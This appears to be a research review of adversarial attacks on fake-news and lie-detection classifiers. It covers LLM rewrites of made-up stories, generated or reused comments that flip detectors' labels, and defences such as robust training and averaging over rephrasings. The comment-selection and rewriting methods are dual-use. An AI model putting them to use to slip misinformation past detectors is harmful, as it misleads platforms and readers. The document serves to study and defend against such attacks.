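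Tone can also change when nobody intends it to. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three language models paraphrase news about COVID-19. All 17 detectors they tested did worse on the paraphrases, though usually not by much. The F1 of a detector built on BERT fell from 0.93 to 0.88 with the most damaging paraphraser. Das and Dodge looked at which words had influenced the detectors and concluded that shifts in sentiment were a possible reason for the drop. Some paraphrases changed in sentiment despite a high BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On a second collection, of short political statements, paraphrasing helped some detectors and hurt others.

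### Personal stories and lie detection

Attacks on lie-detection classifiers, which label a statement truthful or deceptive from its wording alone, change how somebody tells a personal story. The main test data come from Hippocorpus, a collection of personal stories. Some people wrote about a memorable event in their lives and summarised it in two or three sentences. Others received only the summary and made up a story to match.

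In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) had a language model rewrite 262 of the made-up stories to seem truthful. The stories' labels remain correct because a made-up story is still made up after the model adds details.

In the first of two studies, 981 people judged the stories. Those who rated how truthful each story seemed did no better than chance, even on the originals. After a rewrite with no particular strategy, they rated the lies as more truthful than the true stories. Others rated only how detailed each story was, because true accounts tend to contain more detail. They did slightly better than chance on the originals, but not reliably after rewriting. The classifiers were more robust. One built on a language model fell from 78% to 71% accuracy, while a simple one that only counts words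 and short phrases stayed at 64%.

In the second study, the researchers tailored each rewrite to a particular judge. For human judges, they told the language model to make the story seem more detailed. For the word-counting classifier, they gave the model the ten most influential terms, such as "ago" and "year", and the classifier's current score.

| Rewrite aimed at | Human judges | Word-counting classifier |
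|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Chance level | 63% accuracy |
| The classifier | Better than chance | 51% accuracy |

Each attack worked only on its intended target. Fooling the classifier required a few particular words that made little difference to people, while the details that people responded to had little effect on the classifier.

As a check on whether rewriting had changed the meaning, 244 other people rated whether each story followed realistically from its summary. Rewriting made no difference to the ratings. This test is loose because a three-sentence summary leaves room for many new details. One rewritten holiday story in the first study, for example, had gained a lake shimmering in the moonlight.

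### The strategies that people and models reported

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared human attackers with the language model Llama 3.3. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to reverse the label that a classifier with 78% accuracy gave to one statement, and saw the classifier's label and confidence after every attempt. The study used only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

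Llama made lies pass as true in 90.6% of cases, compared with 52.7% for people. But it made true statements look like lies in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 52.2% for people.

Much of Llama's success came from paraphrasing alone. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true, while the first attempt of a deliberate attack succeeded 53.8% of the time. So a person who has a language model tidy up a made-up story may fool this classifier without meaning to.

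Afterwards, the attackers described their strategies, and software sorted the answers into four groups. The table shows how often the attacks in each group succeeded.

| Reported strategy | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Making it sound more or less authentic | 16 of 29 (55%) | 117 of 172 (68%) |
| Changing details | 36 of 49 (73%) | None reported |
| Changing emotion | 31 of 63 (49%) | 33 of 106 (31%) |
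| General rephrasing | 34 of 82 (41%) | None reported |

To make a true statement seem false, one person wrote that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of "passed away", hoping the callous tone would look like lying. Another removed specifics, such as the food at a meal. For people, changing details worked best and changing emotion was about average.

Llama's low success rate when it reported using emotion may reflect the task rather than the strategy. The figures combine two tasks, and Llama nearly always succeeded with lies but nearly always failed with true statements. The rate would therefore be low if Llama mostly reported using emotion when it had to make a true statement look false. Llama also described its changes only after making them, and it usually listed several, of which the software counted only the main one.

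The texts themselves are better evidence. People cut sensory and contextual detail and added words about thinking to make a statement look false, and did the reverse to make it look true. Llama made much the same changes in both cases. It also raised the share of positive words by an average of 1.8 percentage points, while people hardly changed it.

People's rewrites strayed further from the original meaning than Llama's. Raters scored how well each text fitted the summary, giving people's rewrites 3.15 out of 5, Llama's 3.66 and the originals 3.56. The researchers dropped the 70 worst human attempts before calculating the success rates. The classifier also barely works outside Hippocorpus. It was right only 51% to 59% of the time on hotel reviews, opinions, stated plans and court transcripts, so the attackers may have learned to imitate quirks of Hippocorpus rather than general signs of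 lying.

### Emotional framing and human readers

Emotion might also mislead by distracting readers from bad reasoning. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, using short fallacious arguments from educational websites. They had language models add emotion to the arguments by using loaded words, telling a short personal story, or asking the reader to picture a scene. They dropped a fourth method, vivid language, because it often changed the reasoning. Three people then read each of 1,000 arguments, 200 original and 800 with added emotion, and chose one of five fallacies or "none".

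The readers' macro-F1 for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.56 on the originals to an average of 0.48 on the emotional versions. Loaded words and stories each lowered it to 0.47, and imagery to 0.51. The share of arguments that readers considered fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. But readers rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing on average.

Readers who felt fear scored 0.28, those who felt sadness 0.34, those who felt nothing in particular 0.44 and those who felt enjoyment 0.53. The researchers didn't control what readers felt, and the models often failed to convey the intended emotion, so these scores don't show that fear makes people reason badly. Some readers may have felt afraid because they had missed the flaw and believed the argument.

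The drop in detection has other possible explanations. In a preliminary check, about 11% of the emotional versions had not kept the original fallacy, although the researchers then chose models and methods that did better. If some rewrites repaired or changed the flaw, readers who gave a different answer for those weren't wrong. The collection also contains no sound arguments, so readers who chose "none" more often may have become less suspicious in general without getting worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

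The experiment is still decent evidence that emotional framing makes fallacies harder for people to identify, but it didn't test a classifier. Researchers could give the same pairs of arguments to a fallacy detector, but there is no good reason to expect the same result. When Kleinberg and colleagues rewrote lies to target human judges, the judges' accuracy fell to chance, while the word-counting classifier was about as accurate as before.

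## Which kind misleads fake-news detectors most

When a story breaks, there may be nothing to check it against yet, and a well-written false story can look much like a true one. Comments give a detector more evidence. A reader who lives nearby may contradict the story, or several people may ask for a source. A comment-aware detector learns from past news which reactions tend to appear under fake or real stories.

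This also lets outsiders change the verdict from random social media accounts, as Penn State explained when its researchers published an early attack of this kind.

### Comments written to move a detector

Le, Wang and Lee (2020) built that early attack, *MALCOM*, by training a text generator to write comments that read like real ones, stay on the topic of the headline and push a detector towards a chosen label. They trained it against one detector to which they had full access, then tested its comments on five others not used in training. The news came from GossipCop and from PHEME, a collection of rumours about nine breaking events.

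When the attack aimed for the label "real", the five unseen detectors gave that label about 90% of the time. The results include a baseline far above zero, apparently the rate without an attack, so the 90% doesn't seem to be the share of correct labels that flipped. The table averages the published rates over the five detectors and both collections.

| Added comment | Articles labelled "real" |
|---|---|
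| Baseline | 54% |
| Copied from a similar article that had the target label | 74% |
| The same copied comment, altered by TextBugger | 79% |
| Written by MALCOM | 89% |

TextBugger, a 2018 attack, misspells words or swaps them for similar ones, so the third row gives some idea of the effect of surface errors in a comment. They helped, but most of the effect came from the copied comment. Surface errors were also easy to stop. When Le and colleagues filtered out misspelled and off-topic comments, TextBugger's success rate fell by about 68%. The spelling check also removed around a third of the genuine comments, which would be a serious drawback on a real platform.

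These tests used articles with no comments yet, which is the easiest case for an attacker. In a further test, the attacker had full access to the detector, and the GossipCop articles had up to 20 existing comments. MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time when it added two malicious comments for every five existing ones.

A comment generated by MALCOM, "he's a conservative from a few months ago", made a detector label a real *Guardian* story fake. The comment contains no misspelling, no argument and hardly any emotion. The generator had learned what changed the detector's label, which didn't have to be anything that would mislead a person.

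In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, Koren, Underwood and colleagues reused comments written by real people instead of generating new ones. They presented the attack in 2024 and published a journal version in 2025. They chose real comments because software could identify synthetic ones with 99% accuracy. Le and colleagues had found MALCOM's comments much harder to spot. People recognised them 61% of the time, and a simple classifier was right 68% of the time.

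The attack first measures how much each comment affects the detector's view of the article it came from:

influence of comment c = P(fake, with only c) − P(fake, with no comments)

P(fake) is the detector's confidence that the article is fake. If a real article scores 0.40 without comments and 0.15 with one comment, that comment's influence is −0.25. An attacker who wants a fake article to pass as real would look for comments like this under real articles and add one to the fake article.

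Koren and colleagues tested comments on the same topic as the target article and generic comments that would fit almost any article. Both kinds matched or beat MALCOM and the copied comments in nearly every case. Comments on the same topic were particularly good at getting fake news labelled real. dEFEND, a detector designed for fake news, resisted the attack better than the general-purpose model RoBERTa, though the two had similar accuracy.

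In *A New Attack Surface*, Ahmed and Spezzano (2026) combined the two approaches. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word or word fragment contributed to a model's output, to find those that pushed a detector towards "fake" or "real". A language model then wrote natural-sounding comments containing them. Ahmed and Spezzano describe the results as competitive with the earlier attacks, with higher success rates.

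All of these attacks select comments by their effect on a detector, so a successful comment could be angry, illogical or neither. To find out which kind misleads detectors most, researchers would need to choose the kind first and then measure its effect.

### Emotional comments came first

Tong and colleagues ran that experiment in the work now called *CogniDir*. They used two collections of Chinese posts, Weibo16 (182 test items) and Weibo20 (296), and an English collection of rumours, RumourEval-19 (55). The news items had an average of six comments each.

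Three language models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B) wrote the malicious comments, so that the results would depend less on one model's style. For each comment, the model first identified the main content of the news, the opinion in an existing comment and the direction in which to mislead. It then wrote a comment of the assigned kind: fact distortion, logical confusion or emotional manipulation.

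Human raters checked 30 comments for each combination of collection, true label and kind, or 540 in all. They accepted similar shares of each kind: 92.1% of the fact distortions, 90.3% of the logical confusions and 89.4% of the emotional comments.

Tong and colleagues then measured how often each kind changed their own detector's label from correct to wrong. They tested the detector as it was before they trained it to resist attacks. It uses the language model BERT to turn the article and each comment into numbers, combines those numbers and labels the article "real" or "fake".

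| Kind of comment | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.206 |
| Logical confusion | 0.241 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.283 |

Their training records show the same order. Early in training, the detector's average accuracy on separate validation items was 0.82 for distorted facts, 0.69 for confused logic and 0.59 for emotional comments. These sets were larger, with 1,341 items in all, and the gaps were wider, which makes the order more credible for this detector. However, a model that has barely started training may have different weaknesses from a finished one.

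The average success rate rose with the number of malicious comments, from 0.145 with none to 0.287 with three. Three is a lot for an article with only about six comments, so the effect could be much smaller for a popular post with hundreds.

It is unclear whether emotional comments mislead detectors more about real news or fake news. GenFEND made more errors on real news in one Weibo collection and more on fake news in the other. The success rates by kind come from a different detector, so the two sets of results can't be combined.

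### Nine other detectors

Tong and colleagues also attacked nine existing detectors. Four were general language models with no training for the task, and five were specialised fake-news detectors. The table shows macro-F1 before and after the attack.

| Detector | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.322 → 0.291 | 0.345 → 0.292 | 0.294 → 0.238 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.686 → 0.334 | 0.654 → 0.315 | 0.468 → 0.184 |
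| Llama-3-8B | 0.598 → 0.324 | 0.582 → 0.363 | 0.377 → 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.831 → 0.282 | 0.823 → 0.367 | 0.553 → 0.343 |
| dEFEND | 0.902 → 0.727 | 0.884 → 0.557 | 0.648 → 0.407 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 → 0.366 | 0.872 → 0.436 | 0.628 → 0.377 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 → 0.578 | 0.892 → 0.640 | 0.662 → 0.456 |
| L-Defense | 0.882 → 0.706 | 0.860 → 0.666 | 0.610 → 0.343 |
| ARG | 0.884 → 0.619 | 0.812 → 0.576 | 0.712 → 0.440 |

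Malicious comments made every detector do worse in every collection, so the weakness isn't limited to one design. But good results on ordinary comments are little help in predicting how well a detector will handle malicious ones. On Weibo16, dEFEND and Dual-CAN scored within 0.01 of each other with ordinary comments and 0.36 apart with malicious ones.

Qwen2.5-32B's score falls most sharply on Weibo16, from 0.831 to 0.282. A model that labelled all 182 test items fake would score 0.278, so the attack may have made Qwen call almost everything fake, although other patterns of error could produce the same score. If Qwen did call almost everything fake, the comments meant to make fake news look real failed, and the drop came entirely from real news being labelled fake.

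The size of the fall also depends on how much randomness the model uses when choosing each word. The main tests allowed a little (a temperature of 0.2). When Tong and colleagues switched to greedy decoding, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, Qwen fell from 0.805 to 0.495. That loss of 0.31 is still serious, but smaller than the 0.55 in the main tests. It's odd for such a small amount of randomness to matter so much. Perhaps Qwen was close to undecided on many items, or perhaps something else differed between the runs.

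Tong and colleagues conclude that the setting makes little difference, because the scores of the four language models changed by an average of only 0.014, but rises and falls cancel out in that average. Greedy decoding changed Qwen's three Weibo16 scores (before the attack, after it, and with a defence) by −0.026, +0.213 and −0.187, which sum to zero. If every change is counted as positive, the average over all four models and three collections is 0.068, almost five times as large.

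### How firm is the ranking?

The scores for the nine detectors aren't split by kind of comment, so the ranking is based on one detector. The ranking might change for a detector that weighs comments differently.

The smallest test set, RumourEval-19, is another weak point because it has only 55 items. The detector probably classified about 45 of them correctly before the attack. If the averages weight the three collections equally, about five more flipped labels in this one would close the gap between fact distortion and logical confusion, and about six would close the gap between logical confusion and emotional manipulation. Chance could easily produce either gap with so few items. The 7.7-point gap between fact distortion and emotional manipulation is harder to explain by chance.

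Tong and colleagues repeated their main tests, running their own detector and GenFEND three times each. The scores under attack were fairly steady, with standard deviations of 0.013 to 0.025. But the repeats cover only overall macro-F1, not the success rates for each kind of misleading text. They also use the same news items each time, so they can't show how much the choice of items matters.

The rate of 0.145 with no malicious comments is a more basic problem. By the paper's definition of attack success, it should be zero, because no comments were added that could flip a label. The researchers may have counted the detector's ordinary mistakes. Its scores before the attack suggest that it got roughly one item in ten wrong, which would explain most of the 0.145 but not all.

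This affects the size of the differences but probably not the order, since a detector's mistakes without malicious comments can't depend on the kind of comment. If each of the three averages includes the same 0.145, the comments themselves account for about 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14. Emotional comments would then be more than twice as effective as distorted facts, rather than 1.4 times as effective. The reported doubling from no comments to three would be meaningless, because the starting point should have been zero.

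The ranking also leaves out surface errors, since the renamed category of fact distortion covers invented facts rather than misspellings. The TextBugger results in the MALCOM tests are better evidence on misspelled comments, although they mix misspellings with word swaps.

Fact-checking tests by João Leite and colleagues give some support for this order, though the task is different. When the classifier had no evidence, emotional rewrites also misled it more than errors of reasoning did. But techniques that changed the wording, such as vagueness, misled it slightly more than either, and Tong and colleagues' comparison has no such category.

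### Type or strength?

Tong and colleagues explain the order by saying that the surrounding context offsets the "lexical noise" of distorted facts, while emotional comments change the sentiment and so mislead the detector badly. They didn't measure whether sentiment was what changed the labels, so this is a hypothesis.

Another hypothesis is that the emotional comments were stronger. In the published examples under the health bureau's report of no new cases, the logical comment asks why people still need masks, then says that either the treatment doesn't work or the data is fake. The report could still be true under the first option. The emotional comment cites a friend at the hospital, alleges hidden deaths and tells readers "Don't believe the official numbers". It makes a more serious accusation and rejects the report outright. It also invents a fact, which makes it much like a fact distortion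 with fear added. These are single examples and may not be typical, but the method did not ensure that the three kinds were equally strong.

Tong and colleagues also found that emotional comments lie slightly further from ordinary comments than the other kinds do. A detector might react more to them because they are unusual rather than because they are emotional. Or the distance might just reflect their emotion. The difference is small, so it may explain only part of the gap.

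Misleading texts of the same kind can vary greatly in strength. In Wan and colleagues' MISBELIEF experiments, comments that had hardly affected GPT-5 became persuasive after a single round of revision. A carefully written fact distortion could therefore be far more effective than the ones Tong and colleagues tested, and might well be more effective than an average emotional comment.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing a mild and a strong version of each kind. Under the report that the town's tap water passed all 12 safety tests, the comments might look like this:

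| Kind | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | "I heard they had to repeat one of the tests." | "All 12 tests failed. The report is false." |
| Flawed reasoning | "My dentist drinks bottled water, so maybe the tests missed something." | "My dentist drinks bottled water. That proves the report is false." |
| Emotional narrative | "I still feel a bit uneasy giving it to the baby." | "I'm terrified for my baby. The report is false!" |

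People who didn't know the purpose of the test could first rate how strongly each comment disputes the report, so that the researchers could match the three kinds of comment more closely for strength. If strong comments flipped far more labels than mild ones, and the three kinds flipped about the same number at each strength, then strength would explain the published order. If emotional comments still flipped the most labels at both strengths, the detector would be vulnerable to emotion itself.

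## Training a classifier against all three kinds

In robust training, developers train a classifier on attacked examples with their correct labels so that it learns to resist the attacks. For example, they might take the report that the town's tap water passed all 12 safety tests, add the comment "I'm terrified for my baby. The report is false!" and keep the label "real". After training on enough examples like this, the classifier should stop treating a frightened comment as a sign of fake news.

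Developers also have to decide how many examples of each kind of attack to train on. Some kinds may be harder to learn to resist than others, so an equal mix may not be best. Ordinary training lowers the average error over all examples, and a classifier can reach a good average while staying weak against one kind. Suppose attacks on one detector succeed 5% of the time with distorted facts, 5% with flawed reasoning and 35% with emotional comments, while attacks on another succeed 18% of the time with each. The first detector has the better average (15%), but an attacker who discovers its weakness will succeed 35% of the time with emotional comments.

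Researchers faced this problem earlier with image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, argued that average error shows the trade-off between kinds of attack most clearly but isn't the best measure of security. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes training on the average as appropriate when the attacker picks a kind of attack at random, and training on the worst kind as appropriate when the attacker picks whatever works best.

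*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found that both methods could leave the worst-case error higher than necessary. Some training examples also make classifiers less robust to other changes, as images damaged by JPEG compression did in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025).

### How CogniDir divides the comments

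Tong and colleagues designed CogniDir to give more training to the kinds of comment that a detector handles worst. It allots six malicious comments to each news item and works as follows:

1. Start with equal numbers of the three kinds and train the detector for one round.
2. Test it on three validation sets, each with only one kind of malicious comment. Record the accuracy a and the average loss for each kind.
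3. Turn the loss into a measure of confidence, q = exp(−loss).
4. Compute a vulnerability score, s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q).
5. Set each kind's share of the comments to its (s + 1) divided by the sum of (s + 1) over all three kinds.
6. Draw new comments in those proportions, train for another round and return to step 2.

The loss for one item is the negative natural log of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label, so q is the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the detector gives the correct label 0.9 for one item and 0.4 for another, q is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Unlike accuracy, q distinguishes a detector that is confidently right from one that is barely right.

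Adding 1 to each score keeps the shares fairly even. If all three scores lie between 0 and 1, each kind gets between 20% and 50% of the comments.

The example below uses the accuracies that Tong and colleagues reported at the start of training, with invented confidences.

| Kind of comment | Accuracy a | Confidence q | Score s | Share | Share of six comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 31% | 1.86 |
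| Flawed reasoning | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 34% | 2.04 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 35% | 2.10 |

CogniDir can only add whole comments, so it rounds each number down and gives any leftover comments to the kinds with the largest remainders. Rounding down gives one, two and two, which leaves one of the six comments to assign. It goes to fact distortion, which was rounded down from 1.86. The next round therefore uses two comments of each kind, even though the detector was 23 points less accurate on emotional comments than on distorted facts.

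The scores would have to differ much more to change the split. With the other two scores unchanged, emotional comments would get three of the six places only if their score rose from 0.68 to above 1.4. At the same accuracy, their confidence would have to be about 0.1 instead of 0.55. The real confidences may have been more uneven than these invented ones, but with only six comments the method can easily have no effect. Sixty comments would divide into 19, 20 and 21. Developers could also keep six and choose the kind of each at random, using the shares as probabilities, so that the proportions were right over the whole training set.

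### When the score misses a weakness

The score also fails at an extreme. Suppose emotional comments fool the detector every time, so that a = 0, and the detector gives the correct label a probability of only q = 0.01. Then s = −log 0.99, or about 0.01, which is close to the lowest possible score, so the most dangerous kind of comment looks like the safest. If the other two kinds keep their scores from the example, emotional comments get the smallest share, 24%. In this case the mistake doesn't change the split, which still rounds to two, two and two.

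The formula measures the mismatch between accuracy and confidence, plus the uncertainty in the accuracy. A detector that is always wrong and gives the right answer almost no probability has little mismatch and no uncertainty, so its value is near zero. The loss alone would have revealed the problem, since it is 4.6 when the right answer gets a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.29 at 0.75.

No detector in the experiment was nearly this bad, but a milder version of the fault could well occur. With the confidence q held fixed, the score falls as accuracy rises only if q is above 0.5. When q is 0.4, the score is 0.75 for an accuracy of 0.6 and 0.84 for an accuracy of 0.8, so the detector gets more training on the kind of comment it handles better.

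In the October 2025 version of the paper, the general rule was that the score rose with accuracy, which would steer training towards the comments that needed it least. The 2026 formula is a clear improvement. Tong and colleagues say it guarantees that every kind gets some share and that a kind's share grows with its score, but not that the mix is the best possible.

### Gains and ablations

After training, the average attack success rate was 0.116, which Tong and colleagues describe as a 45% reduction. The spread in success rates across the three kinds shrank from over 0.07 to below 0.03. On the validation sets, accuracy rose to 0.90 for distorted facts, 0.83 for flawed reasoning and 0.82 for emotional comments, and the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 0.23 to 0.08.

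The remaining rate of 0.116 may include the detector's ordinary mistakes, as the rates before training apparently did. If so, malicious comments may now change very few labels.

It is less clear that the adaptive shares narrowed the gap. The detector had the most room to improve on emotional comments, so an equal mix could also have narrowed it. Testing this would require comparing CogniDir with a detector trained on two comments of each kind throughout. Tong and colleagues replaced one part of the method at a time in their ablations, but didn't include this comparison. The table shows macro-F1 under attack.

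| Version | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious comments in training | 0.792 | 0.728 | 0.552 |
| Random scores in place of s | 0.821 | 0.792 | 0.613 |
| Shares from a softmax | 0.855 | 0.834 | 0.692 |
| Full CogniDir | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.812 |

In every collection, the first row matches the attacked detector's scores before robust training, so it is probably the same result with a different label. For full CogniDir on RumourEval-19, the ablation table lists 0.822, but the main results list 0.812 and three repeated runs average 0.810.

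The softmax row is the strangest. A standard softmax makes each share proportional to exp(s) instead of s + 1. In the worked example, this gives shares of 30%, 34% and 36%, which again round to two comments of each kind. Methods that choose the same comments should produce similar detectors, yet the reported scores differ by 9 to 12 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because repeated runs of full CogniDir had a standard deviation of only 1.1 to 1.5 points. Either the actual values of s were far more uneven than in the example, or the versions differed in some other way.

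The random scores raise a similar doubt. Random scoring would sometimes assign too many comments to one kind, but the detector should still see plenty of all three over several rounds. Yet with random scores it gained only 3 to 6 points over no robust training, while full CogniDir gained 15 to 26.

In the October 2025 ablations, some variants did worse than a detector with no robust training. These variants still trained on the kinds of comment used in the test, which should have helped at least a little, although a bad mix could conceivably do harm, as the JPEG example shows for images. The overall gain from CogniDir looks real, but these ablations are weak evidence about which part of CogniDir produced it.

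### Shortcuts from generated comments

A detector can also score well by learning the typical wording of the language model that wrote the attacks. If one model writes both the training and test comments, the detector may recognise malicious comments by the phrases that model often uses.

Tong and colleagues warn about this because, when Qwen-32B wrote all the comments, the trained detector scored 0.924 under attack on RumourEval-19, well above the 0.822 it scored with ordinary comments before robust training. That is odd, since malicious comments shouldn't make news easier to classify. With comments from three language models, the score under attack was 0.812, so the researchers used the mixture in their main tests. The difference between the two scores under attack is about six of the 55 test items, and using one generator or three made almost no difference on the Weibo collections.

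Mixing generators makes this shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out, because the same three models wrote the training and test comments. A stricter test would be to train the classifier on comments from two of the models and attack it with comments from the third.

There may be another shortcut, which adding more generators wouldn't remove. Malicious comments are meant to push readers away from the truth. The published comments under the true health report deny it, while one under a misleading appeal for help calls the appeal highly credible. If most of the comments follow this pattern, a detector could learn to predict the opposite of whatever a malicious comment suggests, and it would do very well in the test. But on a real platform, a reader who correctly disputed a fake story might make the detector more likely to label it real.

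Some results fit this explanation. After robust training, two older detectors did better on attacked RumourEval-19 items than they originally had with ordinary comments. L-Defense rose from 0.610 to 0.709 and dEFEND from 0.648 to 0.687. But robust training could also have improved them in general, and the collection is tiny. Researchers could test the explanation by adding honest comments that dispute fake news and support real news. The main results omit the trained detectors' scores on ordinary comments, so readers can't tell whether robust training made everyday performance worse.

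### Training on the worst version of each article

*MANTIS* (2026), published in October, chooses the hardest attack for each article instead of setting shares for whole categories. GPT-5-mini first rewrites every training article in six ways:

- Style: like a mainstream newspaper or like a tabloid.
- Emotion: neutral or more intense.
- Framing: as useful public information or as something to react to and share.

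The rewrites must keep the article's claims, and they keep its label. At each training step, the detector classifies all six. The method picks the rewrite with the highest loss and trains on it together with the original:

total loss = λ × loss on the original + (1 − λ) × loss on the worst rewrite

Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for the original article, 0.40 for the tabloid version and at least 0.60 for the other rewrites. The method picks the tabloid version. With λ = 0.75, the value used for political news, the total loss is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.92, or about 0.27. The tabloid version contributes most of this loss, even though it has only a quarter of the weight.

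This avoids both problems with CogniDir's shares. It requires no rounding, and a rewrite that completely fools the detector has a very high loss, so the method can't treat it as safe.

Articles also appear to differ in which changes make a classifier fail. On celebrity news from GossipCop, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 41 articles only when the style changed, on 42 only when the emotion changed and on 82 only when the framing changed.

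The tests changed one feature at a time to make fake news more sober and real news more sensational. The table shows how often at least one of the three changes made the classifier mislabel news it had previously labeled correctly.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training for the task | 46.15% | 34.92% |
| SheepDog | 16.46% | 8.61% |
| AdSent, trained on neutral rewrites | 8.64% | 12.87% |
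| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on original articles only | 11.84% | 9.13% |
| The same, plus a random rewrite | 9.83% | 8.95% |
| MANTIS | 7.51% | 5.06% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained Llama model comes from ordinary training on unaltered news. On GossipCop, adding random rewrites hardly helped, while choosing the worst rewrite cut the rate from 8.95% to 5.06%. That difference is around 50 articles, which is good evidence for choosing the worst rewrite. On PolitiFact, the difference is only about two of the 90 test articles.

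Two people checked 60 rewrites and found that 58 had kept their factual claims, so changed facts probably explain few of the errors. However, GPT-5-mini wrote both the training and the test rewrites for these collections, so the classifier could use the same kind of shortcut as in CogniDir. MANTIS also beat SheepDog on all four publisher-style attacks from the work that introduced SheepDog, but it beat AdSent on only two, so its advantage over AdSent may depend partly on the kind of rewriting it trained on.

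MANTIS also takes much less computing time to run than AdSent, because it doesn't rewrite incoming articles. On a set of Chinese news, it took 0.167 hours of GPU time, compared with 14.034 for AdSent. But its six rewrites don't cover misspellings or flawed arguments, so it trains the classifier against only one of the three kinds of weakness.

### Rephrasing a text before classifying it

Surface errors may need a different defence. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, start from the idea that rephrasing a text usually removes an attacker's edits, such as an odd character or a synonym chosen to fool the classifier.

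Their system has a language model rephrase each incoming text several times. A detector scores the original and all the rephrasings, and the system uses the average score. Chai and colleagues give a lower limit for the chance of a correct label:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

N is the number of rephrasings, σ² is the variance of the detector's scores for texts with the same meaning, and δ is the distance between the average score and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, the limit is 0 with no rephrasings and 0.9 with nine. The formula assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because one language model may well keep the same misleading phrase in every version.

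The system can use one detector or several. The table shows attack success rates on the PHEME rumours.

| Defence | Character edits | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 56.86% | 58.28% | 43.60% | 74.95% |
| Robust training | 50.64% | 48.70% | 39.67% | 63.41% |
| Averaging over rephrasings, one detector | 16.02% | 16.36% | 23.34% | 31.91% |
| Averaging over rephrasings, five detectors | 12.08% | 15.22% | 14.95% | 19.68% |

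Robust training alone helped only a little, and an attacker who chose the best attack would still have succeeded 63.41% of the time. For one detector, averaging over rephrasings cut the success of character edits and synonyms by about 72%, but that of attacks that already used rephrasing by only 46%. This makes sense because another rephrasing is less likely to undo a change to the whole sentence than to remove a misspelling.

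The full system, ARHOCD, also learns how much weight to give each score. It starts by giving less weight to rephrasings on which the five detectors disagree and to detectors whose scores vary widely between rephrasings. Robust training then alternates between updating the detectors and updating the network that sets the weights. Each is trained on separate data, so that the weights aren't based on how the detectors perform on examples they have already learned.

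Chai and colleagues trained this system on three of the attacks and tested it on the fourth, mixed edits, which succeeded 13.16% of the time. They also combined ordinary robust training with the same five detectors and averaged over several versions of each text. This lowered the attack's success rate against ordinary robust training to 16.29%, so most of the protection seems to come from using many versions and detectors, and only a little from the new training method.

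Rephrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so it is of limited use against flawed reasoning and emotional narratives. It may turn "The watr tests are not relyable" into a clean sentence, but "My dentist doesn't trust the tests, so they must be wrong" will still be a bad argument however it is worded, and a frightening story will usually still be frightening. A detector would have to learn from its training examples to resist both.

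## Whether an attack carries over to other models and tasks

An attack transfers when it works on a target that its makers didn't build it for. Researchers use the word for three different things:

- Transfer between models: a misspelled claim that fools one fake-news classifier also fools another.
- Transfer between kinds of attack: a classifier that has learned to resist misspellings also resists frightening comments. Here it is the resistance that carries over.
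- Transfer between tasks: an attack designed for fake news also works on a spam filter.

An attacker could reuse either the text or the method on another task. For example, an attacker who fooled a fake-news classifier could send the same sentence to a spam filter. To reuse the method instead, the attacker would start from a spam message and run the same search on it, or give a language model the same instructions. If only the method carries over, the two classifiers may not share a weakness, because the search can find a different one each time.

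### The same text on another model

Transfer between models matters most when a platform limits queries, because an attacker can develop the text on a private model and submit only the finished version. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an attack that needs no queries to its target. Competing attacks that relied on queries saw their success rates fall almost to zero as the limit dropped from 20 queries to one.

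Early results were mixed. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tested short phrases that make a classifier misjudge the sentiment of film reviews. Phrases built for an older kind of neural network lowered accuracy by 14% to 51% for a BERT classifier and by 18% to 34% for a classifier of the original design trained on different reviews. But a 2019 survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, found that attacks on text were generally much weaker against another model or on another dataset. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes two later transfer attacks that also had low success rates. One applied general word-replacement rules regardless of each text's meaning, and the other could revise each text only once.

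Models derived from the same model probably share more weaknesses. *Q-FAKER* notes that an attack that uses BERT to suggest words has an advantage when the target is also from the BERT family. Przybyła and colleagues expect attacks on one BERT classifier to work on others.

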